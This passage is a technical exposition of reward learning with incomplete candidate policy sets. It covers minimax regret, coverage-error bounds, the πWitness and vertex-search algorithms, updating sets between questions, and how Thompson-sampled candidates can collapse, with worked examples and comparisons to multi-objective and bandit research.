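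A set of five candidates contains fewer than one in a thousand of 6,100 policies. If many of those policies are about equally likely to be best, the set will nearly always lack the best one. This need not matter, because one of the candidates may earn almost as much. The probability of missing the best policy does not reflect the size of the loss, so a useful measure of an incomplete set has to be in units of return.

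### Regret in the worst case

Regan and Boutilier developed such a measure without using probabilities. They use a set 𝓡 of feasible rewards, which contains every reward function that fits the answers so far. Each answer adds a linear constraint. For example, if someone says that a state's reward is at least 0.3, the program discards every reward function that gives that state less. The remaining reward functions form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and the true reward could be any point in it.

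Their criterion for choosing a policy is minimax regret, which they had earlier used to choose questions in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). Write V(r) for the return of the optimal policy under reward r. A policy's maximum regret is the most it could lose under any feasible reward, and the minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve:

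$$\mathrm{MR}(\pi)=\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[V(r)-G_r(\pi)\big],\qquad \mathrm{MMR}=\min_{\pi}\mathrm{MR}(\pi)$$

One can think of this as a game in which the program picks a policy, then an adversary picks the feasible reward that gives that policy the highest regret, together with the best policy for that reward.

In the example, suppose w is 0.5 and u can be anything from 0 to 0.9, which is close to the central 99% of the Gaussian belief if rewards cannot be negative. Policy A has a maximum regret of 0.4, reached when u is 0.9, and policy C has a maximum regret of 0.5, reached when u is 0. Choosing C with probability 4/9 and A otherwise lowers the maximum expected regret to 0.22, reached at both extremes, and this is the minimax regret.

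The adversary's policy is always nondominated, because it is optimal for the reward the adversary chose. The program can therefore compute the exact minimax regret by comparing its policy only with the nondominated ones. It also never needs to give a dominated policy positive probability in its own random choice, as *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) points out. But the full nondominated set is often too large to use, so Regan and Boutilier asked what happens when the program has only part of it.

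Write V_c(r) for the return of the best stored policy under r. The coverage error of the candidate set is

$$\varepsilon=\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[V(r)-V_c(r)\big]$$

In the example, a set containing only A and B has a coverage error of 0.4, because C beats both by that much when u is 0.9. Adding C reduces the error to zero. For every possible u, either A or C is optimal, although neither is safe on its own, since their maximum regrets are 0.4 and 0.5.

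A program with a coverage error of zero can still choose badly, because it has to find out which stored policy is best. Until it learns about u, its minimax regret remains 0.22. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) use the same measure for problems in which the rewards are known but the effects of actions are not. They also describe it as a guarantee that leaves out what it takes to identify the best policy in the set.

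### One coverage error or two

Regan and Boutilier state without proof that a program which compares its policy only with the stored ones understates the minimax regret by at most ε, and that the policy it chooses has a maximum regret within 2ε of the best achievable.

Both follow from the definition of ε. For every feasible reward, V(r) is at least V_c(r) and at most V_c(r) + ε. Let MR_c(π) be the maximum regret that the program computes for π when it uses V_c in place of V. Subtracting the return of π and taking the largest value over all feasible rewards gives

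$$\mathrm{MR}_c(\pi)\;\le\;\mathrm{MR}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathrm{MR}_c(\pi)+\varepsilon$$

This holds for every policy. Choosing the policy that makes each expression smallest gives the first bound, where MMR_c is the smallest computed maximum regret:

$$\mathrm{MMR}_c\;\le\;\mathrm{MMR}\;\le\;\mathrm{MMR}_c+\varepsilon$$

Now let π̃ be the policy the program chooses, so that MR_c(π̃) = MMR_c. Using the right half of the first line and then the left half of the second,

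$$\mathrm{MR}(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;\mathrm{MMR}_c+\varepsilon\;\le\;\mathrm{MMR}+\varepsilon$$

So a single ε is enough, rather than the published 2ε. The argument requires that the program may choose any policy, including ones it has not stored. Two of the three methods in Regan and Boutilier's comparison allow this, including the fastest. A stopping rule in their later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), also adds ε only once, ending the questioning when MMR_c + ε falls below an acceptable level. This rule is safe by the inequality above.

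No smaller multiple of ε would work in general. In the example with only A and B stored, ε is 0.4 and the program chooses A, whose maximum regret is 0.18 above the best achievable. If the upper limit on u rises from 0.9 to 10, the gap grows to 95% of ε, and it gets closer to ε as the limit rises further.

The factor of 2 matters when the program may only mix stored policies, as in a method by Xu and Mannor that Regan and Boutilier also tested. To see why 2ε is enough there, let the adversary choose a random reward with mean r̄, which is itself feasible because 𝓡 is convex. The best stored policy earns V_c(r̄) on average against this adversary, at most ε less than the best policy of all. By the minimax theorem, which lets the adversary move first without changing the value of the game,

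$$\max_{\text{random } r}\big\{\mathbb E[V_c(r)]-V_c(\bar r)\big\}\;\le\;\max_{\text{random } r}\big\{\mathbb E[V(r)]-V(\bar r)\big\}+\varepsilon=\mathrm{MMR}+\varepsilon$$

The left side is the minimax regret that the program computes when it can only mix stored policies. The program's true maximum regret can be another ε higher, because the adversary can use policies that the program did not store.

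A variant of the example shows that one ε would not be enough in this case. Let w take any value between 0 and 1, let C be worth exactly 0.7, and add a policy D worth 1.2 − 2.2w. Each of the four policies is optimal for some w. If the program stores only A and B, the coverage error is 0.2.

| What the program may do | Its choice | Computed maximum regret | True maximum regret | Excess over the best achievable |
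|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix A and B, compare with A and B | Half A, half B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Choose any policy, compare with A and B | C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Choose any policy, compare with all four | 80% C, 20% A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

The excess of 0.26 is more than ε but less than 2ε. When the program can choose freely, it picks C, which it had not stored, because C does reasonably well against both A and B.

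These results do not directly bound IDRL's final regret. A Gaussian posterior excludes no value of u, so the worst-case coverage error is infinite unless one excludes unlikely rewards. IDRL also maximises expected return instead of minimising maximum regret. If the posterior mean of u were 0.55 and IDRL had never queried it, IDRL would choose C in its final plan, and would lose 0.4 if the true u were 0.1. The plan would still be the best available on average, but it could do worse than the candidates.

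### Why the error is always optimistic

An incomplete set can make a policy look better than it is, but never worse, because the program measures regret against the best stored policy and adding a missing one cannot lower that benchmark. When only A and B are stored, A's computed maximum regret is 0, but its true maximum regret is 0.4. The expected gain from learning more can also be understated. It is zero among the candidates, although learning u would reduce the average loss by 0.04.

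This optimism is particularly harmful because the program uses the same calculation to choose questions and to decide when to stop. In their 2011 experiments, Regan and Boutilier chose each question by multiplying the uncertainty about a state's reward by the time the current policy spends in that state. Policy A spends no time at the third site, so a question about u scores zero however uncertain u is. Their stopping rule adds ε, which at least keeps the program from stopping too early, since 0 + 0.4 is well above any strict limit on regret. IDRL has no such correction. But adding ε does not make the program ask about u, and in Regan and Boutilier's experiment with a frozen set, the guaranteed regret stopped falling long before it reached zero.

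An estimate of ε can also be too low. Engelen and colleagues estimated it by drawing 1,000 settings of the unknown quantities and recording the largest loss, and they note that this understates the true value because the worst setting may not be among those drawn. An inexact planner can lower the estimate further. The proofs above do not require the stored policies to be optimal for any reward, so they hold even for poor candidates, as long as ε is measured against the true optimum. But if the program has only its own planner to estimate that optimum, and the planner can fall short by e, the true coverage error can exceed the measured one by e.

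### When an omission does no harm

Suppose the program misses C but has stored another policy, C′, that reaches the same site by a slightly longer route and is worth u − 0.02. The coverage error of {A, C′} is 0.02. The difference between the two candidates also depends on u, so the program queries u. If u turns out to be 0.9, a method that must return a stored policy picks C′ and loses 0.02. IDRL plans again and finds C, so it loses nothing.

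A stored policy makes up for a missing one only if it does well under the rewards that make the missing policy best. A policy with a fixed return of 0.4 would match C's current expected return, but it would not help if u were 0.9 and would not make asking about u worthwhile. B, however, is unnecessary while w is 0.5, since A earns the same.

Close substitutes are common when similar rewards lead to similar returns. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, use this to build small sets of language models for people who weigh qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness differently. Suppose two sets of weights differ by at most δ on each quality, and the absolute values of any model's scores on these qualities add up to at most R. Switching from the first set to the second changes a model's weighted total by at most δR. The best model for the first set is therefore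 at most 2δR worse than the best model for the second when both are scored with the second set, because the first model's total may fall by δR and the other's may rise by δR. With R = 3 and δ = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.12.

In their largest test, Kim and colleagues covered a grid of 14,911 combinations of weights by training only 11 or 12 models and keeping five. Sets of five models trained on randomly drawn weights generally left larger gaps. This suggests that random sampling, which IDRL also uses, is an inefficient way to cover many rewards. The comparison is not entirely even, because the random sets used one training run per stored model, while Kim and colleagues trained more models than they kept. IDRL also samples from a posterior that concentrates on plausible rewards, so it does not need to cover every combination equally well. Kim and colleagues' gaps may also not show a shortfall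 shared by all the models, and the same is true of the regret figures for Lindner and colleagues' larger robots.

Engelen and colleagues found that small sets can also work well when the environment is uncertain. In a simulation of a data centre's cooling system, where the highest possible return was 2,080, the largest loss they found was 14.3 with one stored policy, 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten. A program then tried the ten policies in an environment with unknown settings. After 10,000 trials, it had identified the best of the ten in only about half the runs, but the policy it recommended was almost as good as the best one.

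## Building and updating a candidate set with a known error

The stopping rule that adds the coverage error ε to the computed regret works only if ε is known. The program cannot calculate ε by comparing the stored policies, because the error comes from policies outside the set. Regan and Boutilier developed two algorithms that search for those missing policies. Both require the environment's transition probabilities and linear constraints on the feasible rewards. Only the later algorithm gives a useful error bound at every stage.

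### Searching one action at a time

πWitness, published in 2010, builds the full set of nondominated policies. It uses a basic fact about Markov decision processes. If a policy is not optimal for a reward, changing one action in one state is enough to improve it, provided that a run has some chance of starting in any state. Suppose the stored set has no optimal policy for some feasible reward r. Even the best stored policy under r then has such an improvement, and the improved version beats every stored policy under r. The program can therefore detect any gap by trying single changes to the policies it already has.

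The algorithm works as follows:

1. Plan for any feasible reward, store the policy, and put it on a list of policies to examine.
2. Take a policy from the list. For each state and action, consider an adjusted version that takes this action first when a run starts in that state and otherwise follows the policy.
3. Solve a linear program that looks for a feasible reward under which the adjusted version beats every stored policy. Regan and Boutilier call such a reward a witness.
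4. If there is a witness, plan for it, store the new policy, add it to the list, and repeat step 3. If there is none, go on to the next state and action.
5. Stop when the list is empty. The set now contains an optimal policy for every feasible reward.

Each stored policy requires one planner run and, in a problem with 256 states and 5 actions, about 1,280 linear programs.

If an inexact planner returns a policy in step 4 that the program has already stored, step 3 finds the same witness again and the loop can get stuck. To prevent this, the program can store the current policy with the single action changed permanently, which is at least as good under the witness as the adjusted version. The finished set is then complete even if the planner is poor, because the test in step 3 uses the transition probabilities and not the planner.

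Before the list is empty, however, a witness shows only that a policy is missing. The test measures the gain from changing one action at the start of a run, while the missing policy may differ in many states. Even if the program ran every test and no adjustment gained more than d, the coverage error could be as large as d/((1 − γ)β), where β is the smallest probability of starting in any state. With γ = 0.95 and 256 equally likely starting states, this limit is 5,120 times d. Regan and Boutilier left a usable bound for each step to later work.

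### Why the largest error lies at a vertex

Regan and Boutilier supplied that bound in 2011 with the nondominated region vertex algorithm, which they adapted from Hsien-Te Cheng's method for agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings.

Each stored policy has a region of feasible rewards under which it is the best stored policy. The region is a polytope because each comparison with another stored policy adds one linear constraint. Within it, the best stored return V_c(r) is that policy's return, which is linear in r. The optimal return V(r) is convex because it is the maximum of many linear functions. The loss V(r) − V_c(r) is therefore convex on the region, since it is a convex function minus a linear one.

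Any point in a polytope is a weighted average of its vertices, and a convex function's value at that point is at most the same weighted average of its values at the vertices. The largest loss in each region is therefore at a vertex, so the program can find the coverage error by planning only at the vertices, even though there are infinitely many feasible rewards.

The algorithm starts with a policy that is optimal at one vertex of the feasible set. It finds the vertices of the stored policies' regions, plans at each, and measures the error there, which is how much the planned policy beats the best stored one. It then stores the planned policy with the largest error, updates the regions and repeats. It stops when no vertex has an error above a chosen tolerance δ.

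The four policies from the previous section show how this works. A is worth 1 − w, B is worth w, C is worth 0.7 and D is worth 1.2 − 2.2w, where w can be anything from 0 to 1. The program starts at w = 1, where B is optimal.

| Stored policies | Vertices (values of w) | Largest error | Policy to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0, 1 | 1.2 at w = 0 | D |
| B, D | 0, 0.375, 1 | 0.325 at w = 0.375 | C |
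| B, C, D | 0, 0.227, 0.7, 1 | 0.073 at w = 0.227 | A |
| A, B, C, D | 0, 0.167, 0.3, 0.7, 1 | 0 | None |

With an exact planner, the largest error in each row is the coverage error, so the program can stop at any row with a known coverage error. With δ = 0.1, it would stop at the third row and never store A. The complete run plans at seven different rewards to find four policies. πWitness would run the planner only four times, but the extra runs provide the error bound.

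The number of vertices can grow quickly when the reward has many dimensions. On random problems with 128 states, Regan and Boutilier found that the region vertex algorithm was faster than πWitness, but its speed advantage shrank as the reward dimension increased.

### What an inexact planner adds to the bound

Suppose the planner loses at most e at any vertex. Let V̂(r) be the return of the policy it finds for r. The program stops when V̂(r) − V_c(r) is at most δ at every vertex, and at each of them

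$$V(r)-V_c(r)=\big[V(r)-\hat V(r)\big]+\big[\hat V(r)-V_c(r)\big]\;\le\;e+\delta$$

The true loss is still convex on each region, because that argument never required the stored policies to be optimal. The bound at the vertices therefore holds for every feasible reward:

$$\varepsilon\le\delta+e$$

The planner error enters the bound only once, however many policies the program stores. It can also account for the whole coverage error. If the planner in the example can never find A, it finds nothing better than the stored policies at w = 0.227, and the program measures an error of zero. The true coverage error is 0.073, which equals the planner's loss at that point. When the stopping rule includes this bound, the program cannot certify a regret below e by asking more questions.

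Errors in estimating returns add another term. If simulation estimates every policy's return to within η under every feasible reward, it may understate the planned policy's return by up to η and overstate the best stored policy's return by up to η. The coverage error is then at most δ + e + 2η.

Similar results exist in multi-objective planning, where each policy has several returns, such as cost and delay, and a person's unknown weights combine them. This is mathematically the same as a reward that is linear in unknown parameters. A convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights, and optimistic linear support builds one using Cheng's vertex method. *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty* (Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues, 2014) extends this method to inexact planners. If the planner always achieves at least a fraction 1 −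 ε of the optimal return, then for any weights, so does the best policy in the finished set. The paper's proof assumes that the difference between two convex functions is convex, which is not always true, but the argument for each region above does not need this assumption.

*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) proves the version for error measured as a difference in return, which suits reward learning better than a fraction. If the planner loses at most e and the program checks every vertex until nothing improves, the coverage error is at most e, which is the case δ = 0. Kim and colleagues likewise show that their method for choosing a small set of language models adds the planner's error once to its own. When both errors are factors, they multiply. *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation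 Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) shows that a solver within a factor α of the optimum can produce a set within (1 + ε)α for any chosen ε between 0 and 1.

These bounds require a known limit on e. If the transition probabilities are known, the program can obtain one by computing the largest gain in any state from taking a different action once and then returning to the planner's policy. If this gain is d, the policy's return is within d/(1 − γ) of the optimum. For example, a gain of 0.01 with γ = 0.95 limits the planner error to 0.2.

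Without such a limit, the method can still work, but it has no guarantee. Roijers and colleagues tested this case on 12 road maintenance problems, in which two companies each scheduled three jobs while limiting both costs and traffic delays. An exact planner took about 40 minutes on average to build the full coverage set. With a tree-search planner limited to 0.01 seconds per run, the whole process took 9 seconds, and the largest loss averaged 325. Allowing 20 seconds per run raised the total to 166 seconds, reduced the largest loss to 39, and produced an optimal set in 42% of runs. Roijers and colleagues could measure these losses only because the problems were small enough to solve exactly.

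Planning errors can also misdirect the choice of which weights to train on next. In a game where a submarine trades treasure against time, Alegre and colleagues allowed only 4,000 training steps for each round of policy learning. An older version of optimistic linear support kept storing undertrained policies and using their returns to choose the next weights, and it settled on a set of policies that was not optimal. Alegre and colleagues' method instead estimates the gain from combining the policies it already has, taking in each state the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. It also keeps a set of weights available for further training until the learner meets its stopping criterion. Its largest loss soon fell almost to zero.

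### How many policies are enough

The time needed to build the full nondominated set grows quickly with the number of reward dimensions. In Regan and Boutilier's tests with 64 states, πWitness took about 1 second for two dimensions, 5 seconds for four, 20 minutes for six and 22 hours for eight. From two dimensions to eight, the time grew by a larger factor than the average number of policies, which rose from 2 to 6,116.

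For 64 states and four nominal dimensions, *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, by Eunsoo Oh and Kee-Eung Kim, reports an average of 10,697 policies, while Regan and Boutilier counted 10. Much of this gap is probably due to how they counted dimensions. Regan and Boutilier used yes-or-no attributes with two reward parameters each, one for each value. Raising both parameters by the same amount adds a constant to every policy's return, so only the difference between them can change which policy is best. Eight parameters therefore give four differences that matter, and Regan and Boutilier's count for eight parameters, 6,116, is much closer to Oh and Kim's average.

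The number of states hardly mattered in Regan and Boutilier's two-attribute problems, but it seems to matter more when the reward is more complex. In Oh and Kim's three-dimensional problems, doubling the states from 32 to 64 raised the average from 716 to 1,252.

Most of these policies contribute little. In problems with 256 states and six reward dimensions, Regan and Boutilier found that about 500 policies brought the computed minimax regret to within 2% of the exact value. About 300 were enough with 128 states. Generating the 500 policies took less than two hours on average, and the program could do this before asking any questions. Each regret calculation then took less than 0.4 seconds, fast enough to run between questions.

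The 2% figure comes from comparing the results with exact solutions, which would not be available in practice. The region vertex algorithm measures its own error as it runs. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, its coverage error was well under 1% of the error of an empty set after 500 policies, and close to 0.1% after 2,000. If an empty set counts as earning nothing, these are percentages of the largest possible return. The errors could still be large compared with the regret, which is often much smaller than the return.

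### Crossing from one region to the next

Oh and Kim developed a faster way to find the complete set. A policy is optimal when no single change of action improves it. They treat the reward as unknown, which turns this condition into linear inequalities that define the region of rewards where the policy stays optimal. Their algorithm takes a small step across each side of this region, plans for the reward on the other side, and stores the policy if it is new. The regions fill the feasible set without gaps, so repeating this eventually reaches every region.

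The running time of Oh and Kim's method grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies. Its linear programs do not grow as policies are stored, whereas those in πWitness grow with every stored policy. Oh and Kim also tested a quicker version that follows random straight lines through the reward space and collects the policies along the way.

In their largest problems, this version reduced the regret error to below 5% in 26 seconds, compared with 243 seconds for πWitness, but it needed 730 policies and πWitness needed 72. Getting below 1% took it 33 seconds and 842 policies, while πWitness ran out of time at 20 minutes. The larger sets slow later work because the regret computation includes every stored policy. A partial set from the line method also has no coverage bound.

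The traversal can be more sensitive to planner error than the vertex search. Suppose it starts with B in the four-policy example and crosses to C at w = 0.7. It next crosses to a reward just below w = 0.3, where A is optimal by a tiny margin. A planner that cannot find A returns C, which is already in the set, so the traversal ends without reaching D. The coverage error is 0.5, although the planner's loss never exceeds 0.073. The vertex search with the same planner still finds D, because it plans at w = 0. With more dimensions, the traversal may find another way around the missing region. It can also detect the failure by checking whether the new reward satisfies the inequalities of the policy the planner returned.

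Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, remove nearly all planning from this kind of search. The Pareto front contains every policy that no other policy matches or beats on all objectives. The paper proves that neighboring deterministic policies on the front almost always differ in only one state's action. Its algorithm runs the planner once to find a starting policy. It then evaluates every policy that differs from that one in a single state's action (400 policies in a problem with 100 states and 5 actions) and moves to the neighbors on the front. The algorithm requires known transition probabilities, and it still takes one step for each deterministic policy on the front.

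### Updating the set between questions

Each answer rules out some rewards, and policies that were best only under those rewards are no longer useful. Regan and Boutilier use this to improve the candidate set without making it larger. After each answer, their algorithm solves a small linear program for each stored policy, looking for a remaining reward under which no other stored policy beats it, and removes the policy if there is none. Removing it cannot increase the coverage error, because under every remaining reward some other stored policy is better. The algorithm then fills the free space with new policies, found by continuing the vertex search on the smaller reward set.

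Suppose the program has stored B, C and D, with a coverage error of 0.073, and an answer shows that w is at most 0.25. B is now worth at most 0.25, so the program can replace it with A, which reduces the error to zero. If the answer had instead shown that w is at least 0.4, D would be worth at most 0.32 and the program could remove it. The error would again be zero, without adding a policy, because for every remaining w, either B or C is optimal.

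The updates can run in the background while the person thinks. A candidate set that is a few answers out of date is still safe to use with its old error bound, because that bound holds for a larger set of rewards that includes all the remaining ones.

### A simulated assistant for people with dementia

Regan and Boutilier compared a frozen set with an updated one on a model of a system that guides people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. The task in this version has 14 steps. At each point, the system can wait, give one of several increasingly intrusive prompts, or call a caregiver. More intrusive prompts are more likely to help, but long delays and failed prompts make progress less likely. The reward increases with each completed step and when the task is finished, and decreases with delays and prompts.

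The model has 3,012 state-action pairs and 12 reward dimensions. The program asks a simulated caregiver whether the reward for one pair is at least b. It uses the visit-weighted rule from the previous section to choose the pair, and sets b to the midpoint of that pair's range of possible rewards. The caregiver always answers correctly, so each answer cuts the range in half.

Regan and Boutilier limited the initial set so that computing minimax regret took no more than one second, which left room for less than 5% of the nondominated policies. One version of the program kept this set throughout, and the other had ten seconds after each question to remove and add policies. They measured the guaranteed limit on regret (the computed minimax regret plus the coverage error) as a percentage of its starting value.

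| | Frozen set | Updated set |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to reach 20% of the initial regret limit | Almost 35 | About 12 |
| Final result | Stalls near 18% after about 40 questions | Reaches zero after about 60 questions |

A value of zero proves that the program's policy is optimal, and reaching it took about five questions per reward dimension. The frozen set could not prove optimality, no matter how many questions followed.

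The results compare guarantees rather than the policies' actual losses, so the frozen set may have led to a better policy than its 18% limit suggests. Some of the plateau may also come from an outdated error estimate. An unchanged set's coverage error can fall as answers rule out rewards, as it did when w was at least 0.4, but Regan and Boutilier describe only the updated set's error as decreasing. If the program kept using the frozen set's original error, recalculating it might have lowered the plateau without adding a policy.

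The clear advantage of a frozen set is that many people can share it. In *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (2016), Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy built one set for 50 simulated users, then used pairwise comparisons to find each user's best policy. With three reward dimensions, the set contained about 154 policies and each user answered 16 questions. A method that planned separately for each user needed 42 questions to reach nearly the same error. However, the shared set took about four hours of computation in total, compared with six minutes for planning separately.

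The candidate set had no coverage guarantee. The program used a tolerance of 0.1 to reject new policies that were too similar to stored ones, but this does not limit the loss from policies it never generated. With four dimensions, it stored only 32 policies, and the average error was 0.52. The separate planning method had an average error of 0.49, almost as high, so missing policies may not explain the whole error.

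### Wrong answers and larger problems

The guarantees above depend on correct answers, because each answer permanently removes part of the reward set. Regan and Boutilier's simulated caregiver made no mistakes, but a person who answers 1% of questions wrongly has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 60 questions. A mistake can remove the true reward, after which the program may report zero regret for a policy that is far from optimal.

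A regret guarantee also depends on the policies that were available when the program computed it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies preference learning to heart transplants, notes that a regret bound for one set of possible outcomes generally does not carry over to another. An accurate estimate of the person's weights still applies when the outcomes change. If a robot gains a new route, a program that learned only enough to choose among the old routes may need to ask more questions.

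In larger problems, the transition probabilities are often unknown, and there may be too many vertices to check. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) tests coverage by measuring how closely a mixture of stored policies can reproduce the visitation frequencies of the policy for each preference. If the differences in frequency add up to at most ρ and no state's reward exceeds R in absolute value, the best stored policy's return is at most ρR below that policy's. For learned policies, the program must estimate the frequencies from simulation, and any shortfall between the learned policy's return and the optimal return adds to the loss.

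The vertex search is unnecessary when the list of possible rewards is finite. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) studies finite lists of environments, which may differ in rewards and transitions. One exact planning run per environment is enough to compute the coverage error for the whole list.

A program with noisy answers can make such a list by drawing M new rewards from its posterior. It plans for each reward and compares the result with the best stored policy. If the stored set never falls short by more than δ, then with 95% confidence the loss exceeds δ + e on at most 3/M of the posterior probability. This bound comes from the formula for the chance of missing a policy, (1 − p)^M. With 300 samples, that share is at most 1%, although the loss within it could be large. The check needs 300 planner runs, 60 times as many as IDRL normally uses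 to choose one question.

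## When the candidates become alike too early

When IDRL's candidates all behave the same way, the largest variance between them, vᵀΣv, is close to zero. This is harmless if one policy is almost certainly the best. But the candidates can also collapse, meaning they become alike while clearly different policies could still be the best. A program that stops when the variance is small can therefore stop too early.

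In a collapsed set, no two candidates differ enough to suggest useful questions, though a set that merely lacks the best policy may still contain such a pair.

Suppose that only A and B could be the best policy. In these invented cases, the program has little or no variance left to reduce:

| Situation | Mean lead of A | Standard deviation | Chance that B is better | Candidates | Largest variance between candidates | Expected loss from using A |
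|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 4 | 1 | 1 in 32,000 | All A | 0 | 0.000007 |
| Nearly equal returns | 0.0084 | 0.01 | 20% | A and B | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Collapse | 0.84 | 1 | 20% | All A | 0 | 0.11 |

When the returns are nearly equal, it hardly matters which policy is best. In the collapsed case, the expected loss is about 100 times larger. The program could calculate that loss if it had B, but all its candidates are copies of A.

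### Too few samples

If the policies have posterior probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on of being the best, the chance that N Thompson samples all produce the same policy is

$$P(\text{all agree})=\sum_i p_i^N$$

With probabilities of 80% and 20%, five samples all agree about 33% of the time. Three samples, the number used in IDRL's neural-network version, all agree about 52% of the time. At 95% and 5%, these figures rise to 77% and 86%. Chance agreement therefore becomes more common as the program learns, but it does less harm. With a standard deviation of 1, the expected loss from using A falls from 0.11 to 0.02.

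If the program draws new candidates every round, such an accident usually ends quickly. With probabilities of 80% and 20%, it takes 1.5 rounds on average to get a set with both policies. The accident does lasting harm if the program reuses the set for many rounds or treats zero variance as a signal to stop. A program that stopped at the first such signal would stop in the first round a third of the time, with a 20% chance that B was better. If it waited for three such rounds in a row, its chance of stopping at the first opportunity would be about 3.5%.

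### A posterior that is too confident

More samples do not help much if the posterior is too narrow. In the collapsed case above, A leads by 0.84 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the program wrongly calculates a standard deviation of 0.3. It then draws B about once in 400 samples instead of once in five, and five samples agree 99% of the time. It would need about 1,200 samples instead of 14 to include B with 95% probability.

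The neural-network version of IDRL has a likely source of such overconfidence. Its reward model turns each situation into 64 learned features, then adds them up using a vector of weights θ. After training the whole network, the program fixes the features and considers only the uncertainty in θ. It finds the most probable weights θ̂ and measures how sharply the posterior falls away from them. This is the Laplace approximation:

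$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N(\hat\theta,H^{-1})$$

Here H is the curvature of the negative log posterior at θ̂. A sharp peak has high curvature and gives a narrow Gaussian. Lindner and colleagues call this "a very basic technique for approximate inference".

Every sampled reward uses the same features. If the network gives two situations the same features, no sample can reward them differently, even if the person would. The approximation also leaves out uncertainty about whether the learned features are right, which tends to make the posterior too narrow.

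The Gaussian-process version avoids this problem but can be overconfident in another way. Its covariance depends on which questions the program asked and on the assumed noise, but not on the answers. If the assumed noise is too low, the posterior narrows too quickly, and even surprising answers do not widen it.

Bandit research shows that a slightly wrong posterior can do a lot of damage. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) studies programs that draw from an approximation Q instead of the true posterior Π. The error is often measured by the divergence KL(Q, Π), which many approximation methods minimise. If Q leaves out every reward under which B is best and rescales the rest, this divergence is −ln(1 − p), where p is the posterior probability that B is best. It is 0.22 when p is 20% and 0.01 when p is 1%. An approximation can therefore look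 accurate by this measure and still never produce B.

Phan and colleagues prove that this omission can last forever. In their two-armed example, payoffs from the worse arm give no information about which arm is better. An approximation that always chooses the worse arm therefore never produces evidence that would correct it, so its error stays within the same limit and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For any error limit, however small, there is a prior under which this can happen.

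Phan and colleagues also simulated two arms with mean payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5, using a prior that favored the worse arm. One sampler drew samples with 0.3 times the correct standard deviation. After 100 rounds, it was still mostly choosing the worse arm, although the correct posterior for its data left both arms plausible, so its samples had collapsed in the sense used here. When the narrow sampler was given a posterior based on data that exact Thompson sampling had collected, its regret fell significantly. Poor data therefore caused much of the damage.

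They address this by occasionally choosing a random arm, with a probability that shrinks slowly enough for the program to keep trying every arm. They prove that the average regret per round then falls to zero if the approximation keeps KL(Q, Π) below a fixed limit, even a large one. In simulations with 50 arms, random choices also helped two standard approximations that explored too little. The equivalent for IDRL would be to ask a random question occasionally, although this is an inference from results on bandits.

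### Candidates that continue from earlier ones

IDRL's neural-network version keeps training its existing candidates on newly sampled rewards. This saves computation, but it can make the candidates too similar even if the posterior is correct.

Suppose a single number, such as a car's speed, describes a policy. The best speed varies across the posterior with variance s². Each update moves a candidate a fraction a of the way from its current speed to the best speed for a newly sampled reward. If the posterior stays fixed, the variance of each candidate's speed settles at

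$$\frac{a}{2-a}\,s^2$$

With a = 0.1, the variance among the candidates is 5% of what full planning would produce. Each candidate ends up near an average of the best speeds for many sampled rewards, and these averages are close together because the rewards all come from the same posterior. If the candidates also start from the same policy, their variance after one update is 1% of what full planning would produce.

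This model is much simpler than neural-network training, and Lindner and colleagues' results do not test it directly. They tried seven update schedules on a simulated running robot, with between 10 and 1,000 updates over the same total training time, and 100 worked best. With more frequent updates, each sampled reward gets less training, so averaging could explain why they did not help. But less training could also produce worse policies without making them alike.

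### Discarding policies for good

A program can also cause a collapse by permanently removing policies that appear bad. The clearest example of a rule that does this comes from the transductive linear bandit, in which a program measures some items to choose among others. Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced this problem in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*. One of their examples is a bartender who offers a customer cheap whiskies to learn which expensive one to recommend.

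For a fixed candidate set and a finite number of states, Lindner and colleagues show that reward learning with linear questions is a special case:

| Transductive linear bandit | Reward learning |
|---|---|
| Unknown vector θ* | Rewards r |
| Item z, worth zᵀθ* | Policy with visitation frequencies f, worth fᵀr |
| Measurement x, which gives xᵀθ* plus noise | Question c, which gives cᵀr plus noise |

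RAGE, the algorithm of Fiez and colleagues, starts with every item and works in rounds. In round t:

1. It calculates how to divide its measurements so that the most uncertain difference between any two remaining items becomes as certain as possible.
2. It takes enough measurements to estimate every such difference to within 2^−(t+2), with an error probability of at most δ/t².
3. It removes every item that trails another by at least 2^−(t+2) according to that round's estimates.

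In the first round, the program removes items that appear to trail by at least 1/8. If the estimates are within their stated error, the best item survives, because no other item can appear to lead it by more than 1/8. The program also removes every item that is actually worse than the best by at least 1/4, because such an item must appear to trail by at least 1/8. These thresholds halve every round, and estimating the same difference twice as precisely takes four times as many measurements.

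Fiez and colleagues state that RAGE finds the best item with probability above 1 − δ. But adding the error probabilities allowed in each round gives about 1.64δ, so a cautious user could divide each one by 1.64. In the paper's simulations with δ = 0.05, RAGE never chose the wrong item.

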